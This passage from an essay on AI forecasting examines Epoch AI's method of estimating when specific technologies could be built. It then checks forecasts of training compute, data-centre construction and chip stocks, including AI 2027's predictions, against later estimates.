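Faster growth in chip shipments makes no difference here because there would be no power to run the extra chips. That conclusion is fragile, because if the chips shipped in 2028 need half as much power per agent and owners run those first, the estimate rises from 150 to 260 million jobs. The calculation also leaves out permission, customers' willingness to pay, and the people needed to check the work, all of which would lower the estimate.

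### Estimating one technology at a time

Counting jobs reveals little about what agents might invent. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, expects a vast population of superhuman agents to invent technologies radically faster than people could. She thinks they would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two into this process.

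Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) divides a forecast about AI into two claims. The first is that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible. The second is that enough of these systems could then build almost anything within a couple of years, which assumes that the main obstacle to new technology is a shortage of extremely skilled workers. Epoch AI argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but seldom about how difficult a particular technology is to develop.

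It proposes a procedure with three steps.

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely. An example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State assumptions about the AI. For instance, each agent could replace any remote worker and need one H100 chip to run. The forecaster could also specify how many agents there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
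3. Estimate how long those agents would take, or what resources they would need.

A rough calculation shows what the last step adds. The energy of motion of a probe with mass m and speed v is

(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) × m × c²

where c is the speed of light. For a one-tonne probe at half the speed of light, this comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules, or about 3,900 terawatt-hours. The whole world generates that much electricity in six or seven weeks. If the launcher turned only 1 percent of its energy into motion, one launch would take more than 12 years of the world's electricity. Cleverer agents could design a better launcher, but they could not lower the 3,900. A launch within two years would therefore require them to expand the energy supply first, or to settle for a much lighter probe.

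Time can be estimated in a similar way. A chip takes roughly three months to pass through a factory. If engineers have to build and test each nanotechnology design at that pace, two years allow only eight successive rounds, compared with about 700 if a round takes a day. Cotra's timetable is far more believable with one-day rounds, and chemists and engineers can use evidence to debate how long a round would take.

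Economists have already asked how much AI could speed up economic growth, but gross domestic product is a poor guide to particular inventions. An economy a hundred times as large might or might not have nanotechnology. Others have pointed out that fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly, but not that factories can.

The nearest precedent is exploratory engineering, in which researchers work out in detail how a future technology could function. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used a 1980s probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart to argue that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonize the whole reachable universe. Such studies usually make no explicit assumptions about AI. The only public example Epoch AI could find that comes close to doing so is Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant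 robot labour. His result depends heavily on how long factories take to build, so forecasters need to test different assumptions.

Critics can also say that the future is too uncertain for the exercise to be useful. Epoch AI replies with two successes. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out what a rocket would need, using the formula

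final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket needs to produce about 9.4 kilometres per second of speed, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen produces an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket has to weigh 8.5 times as much as the empty one. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, it would have to weigh 12,000 times as much. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early in proposing three satellites to relay radio and telephone signals around the world.

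Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases and that a full list of attempts might look much worse. The successes also support estimates of resources much better than estimates of time, and Cotra's claim is about time. Tsiolkovsky showed that space travel was possible and which fuel it needed, but his equation did not indicate that it would take 41 years.

Forecasters have a stronger reply to the final objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion agents, each as good as the best human experts, could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter agents could do so too, even if nobody can predict how. This argument sets only a minimum on what smarter agents could do. If expert-level agents would need 30 years, smarter ones might still find a shortcut, and the forecaster would have learned only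 which abilities the shortcut requires.

Cotra may be right. Of nanotechnology and spacecraft, her claim could pass the procedure for one but not the other, and nobody has yet published the calculation for either.

### Training runs by 2030

Forecasts of chips and power are easier to check. In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether developers could keep increasing the compute of their largest training runs fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated separately how large a run each of several constraints would allow, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030.

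| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run it allows, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² |

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained because its weights must be adjusted one step after another. Chips can process more text in each step, but past a certain amount this barely speeds up training.

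Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. It based its estimate of the power needed on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training run required 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts with the same equipment and duration. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, the use of less precise numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

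The supply of compute has kept up with this forecast. Epoch AI lists a site in Indiana with about 1.1 gigawatts, which is already within the range expected for 2030. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. It could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 8-bit precision and 40 percent of its rated speed.

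A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same time would need a site 19 times as large. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues, a large enough site would exist by the middle of 2029. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. If the record grows only as fast as it would between Colossus 2 and Hyperion, a large enough site would arrive in the second half of 2030, just in time.

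Actual training runs have grown more slowly than the sites. The largest run with a published estimate, GPT-6 Astra's, used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. That is 47 times the compute used for GPT-4 three and a half years earlier, which works out to threefold growth a year, below the fourfold trend. The previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, so the record has since grown about 1.7-fold a year. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would require 3.5-fold growth a year from now on.

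Hardware doesn't explain the shortfall, since Colossus 2 could complete a run about 11 times as large as Astra's. A more likely reason is that bigger runs gave disappointing results. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5's initial training would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, but it did not. Developers instead put more compute into experiments, later stages of training and serving customers.

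However, a larger recent run may have gone unrecorded, because about half the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no estimate of training compute.

The 2024 forecast was about what would be feasible, so smaller runs don't refute it. It has held so far, though the last step to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP can't be judged before 2029 or 2030. Its ranking of the constraints can't be judged either, because power and memory are both short in 2026. Growth may slow, however. According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that contribution may end around 2027 because a developer that trains for too long finishes with an outdated method. Losing a third of fivefold growth, measured in orders of magnitude, would leave 2.9-fold growth. Starting from Astra's run, that would lead to about 9 ×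 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2030, a little under half the forecast.

### Would longer waits slow the expansion?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute would soon slow because each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. Renting chips takes almost no time. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months, building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. A $300 billion expansion requires new chip factories, which take four to five years.

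OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

The estimates of building times were good. Epoch AI now finds that gigawatt data centres take about 2.1 years to build. But the predicted slowdown has not arrived. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Its computing power rose about 17-fold in those two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

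The argument depended on investors waiting for results before investing again. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build. If a company waits for each centre to open before ordering one three times as large, its capacity grows 1.7-fold a year. If it instead orders a new centre every year, each three times the size of the last, its capacity triples every year despite the two-year construction time. Longer construction times therefore slow growth only if they also delay the next order.

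Revenue from existing sites rose so quickly that companies did not have to wait for new ones to see whether AI would pay. OpenAI's annualized revenue went from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI had acknowledged that better signals of economic returns could weaken its argument.

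It also predicted that developers would keep increasing the size of their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, while growth in their total compute slowed. According to the published estimates, nearly the reverse happened.

The forecast of an early slowdown has therefore failed. The delay from 2030 to 2035 remains untested because the longest waits begin at a scale no company has reached, when expansion depends on new chip factories. Money could become the limit before companies reach that scale. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth would depend on borrowing or reserves. Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. Signs of a further slowdown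 are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that they may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

### From 10 million chips to 100 million

The compute forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. It projected that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that manufacturers, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, would produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of about 2.25 times a year.

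| Quantity | AI 2027 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| Leading company, end of 2025 | 2.5 million, 2 GW | 1.7 million, 1.9 GW (OpenAI) |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 53 million sold, 42 million running, if the trend holds |
| World stock, end of 2027 | 100 million | 136 million sold, 108 million running, if the trend holds |

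The forecast for 2025 was close partly because two errors cancelled out. Epoch AI found that the stock tripled in 2025, faster than predicted but from a lower starting level. The last two rows extend the 2.5-fold growth in sales and assume that chips start running three months after delivery. That assumption fits a later count of 20.2 million chips running on 31 March 2026, almost exactly the number sold by the end of December.

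Even if sales slow to doubling in 2026 and again in 2027, the number sold will still reach 100 million. Shipments of Google's chips suggest faster growth, since they doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. A rival forecast, Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), is 64.8 million, which would require sales to grow by only 41 percent a year, but it comes from just three people.

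Electricity is more likely to make the forecast wrong. AI 2027 assumed that its leading company would run 2.5 million H100 equivalents on 2 gigawatts, or 800 watts each. OpenAI's 1.7 million required 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1,100 watts each. AI 2027 projected that all AI data centres would need 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027. If that figure is too low by the same proportion, they will need about 84. Manufacturers may well have sold 100 million H100 equivalents by then without there being enough electricity to run them all.

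The scenario was less accurate about training runs. In it, the leading company had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025, but in reality GPT-6 Astra only approached that much compute in September 2026.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 by dividing the actual progress on each measure by the progress it had predicted. Compute was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Across all categories, progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. For example, the group expected a score of 85 percent on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. It had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research.

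These grades cover only the first months of the scenario and predate the models of late 2026. They fit the worked forecast above, in which the number of chips mattered less than how much work an agent does with them. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute, and weighting all 15 equally would have raised the overall pace from 65 to 75 percent.

The AI Futures Project also shows how much one assumption about limits can change a forecast date. In its original scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of that speed, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project also expects growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.
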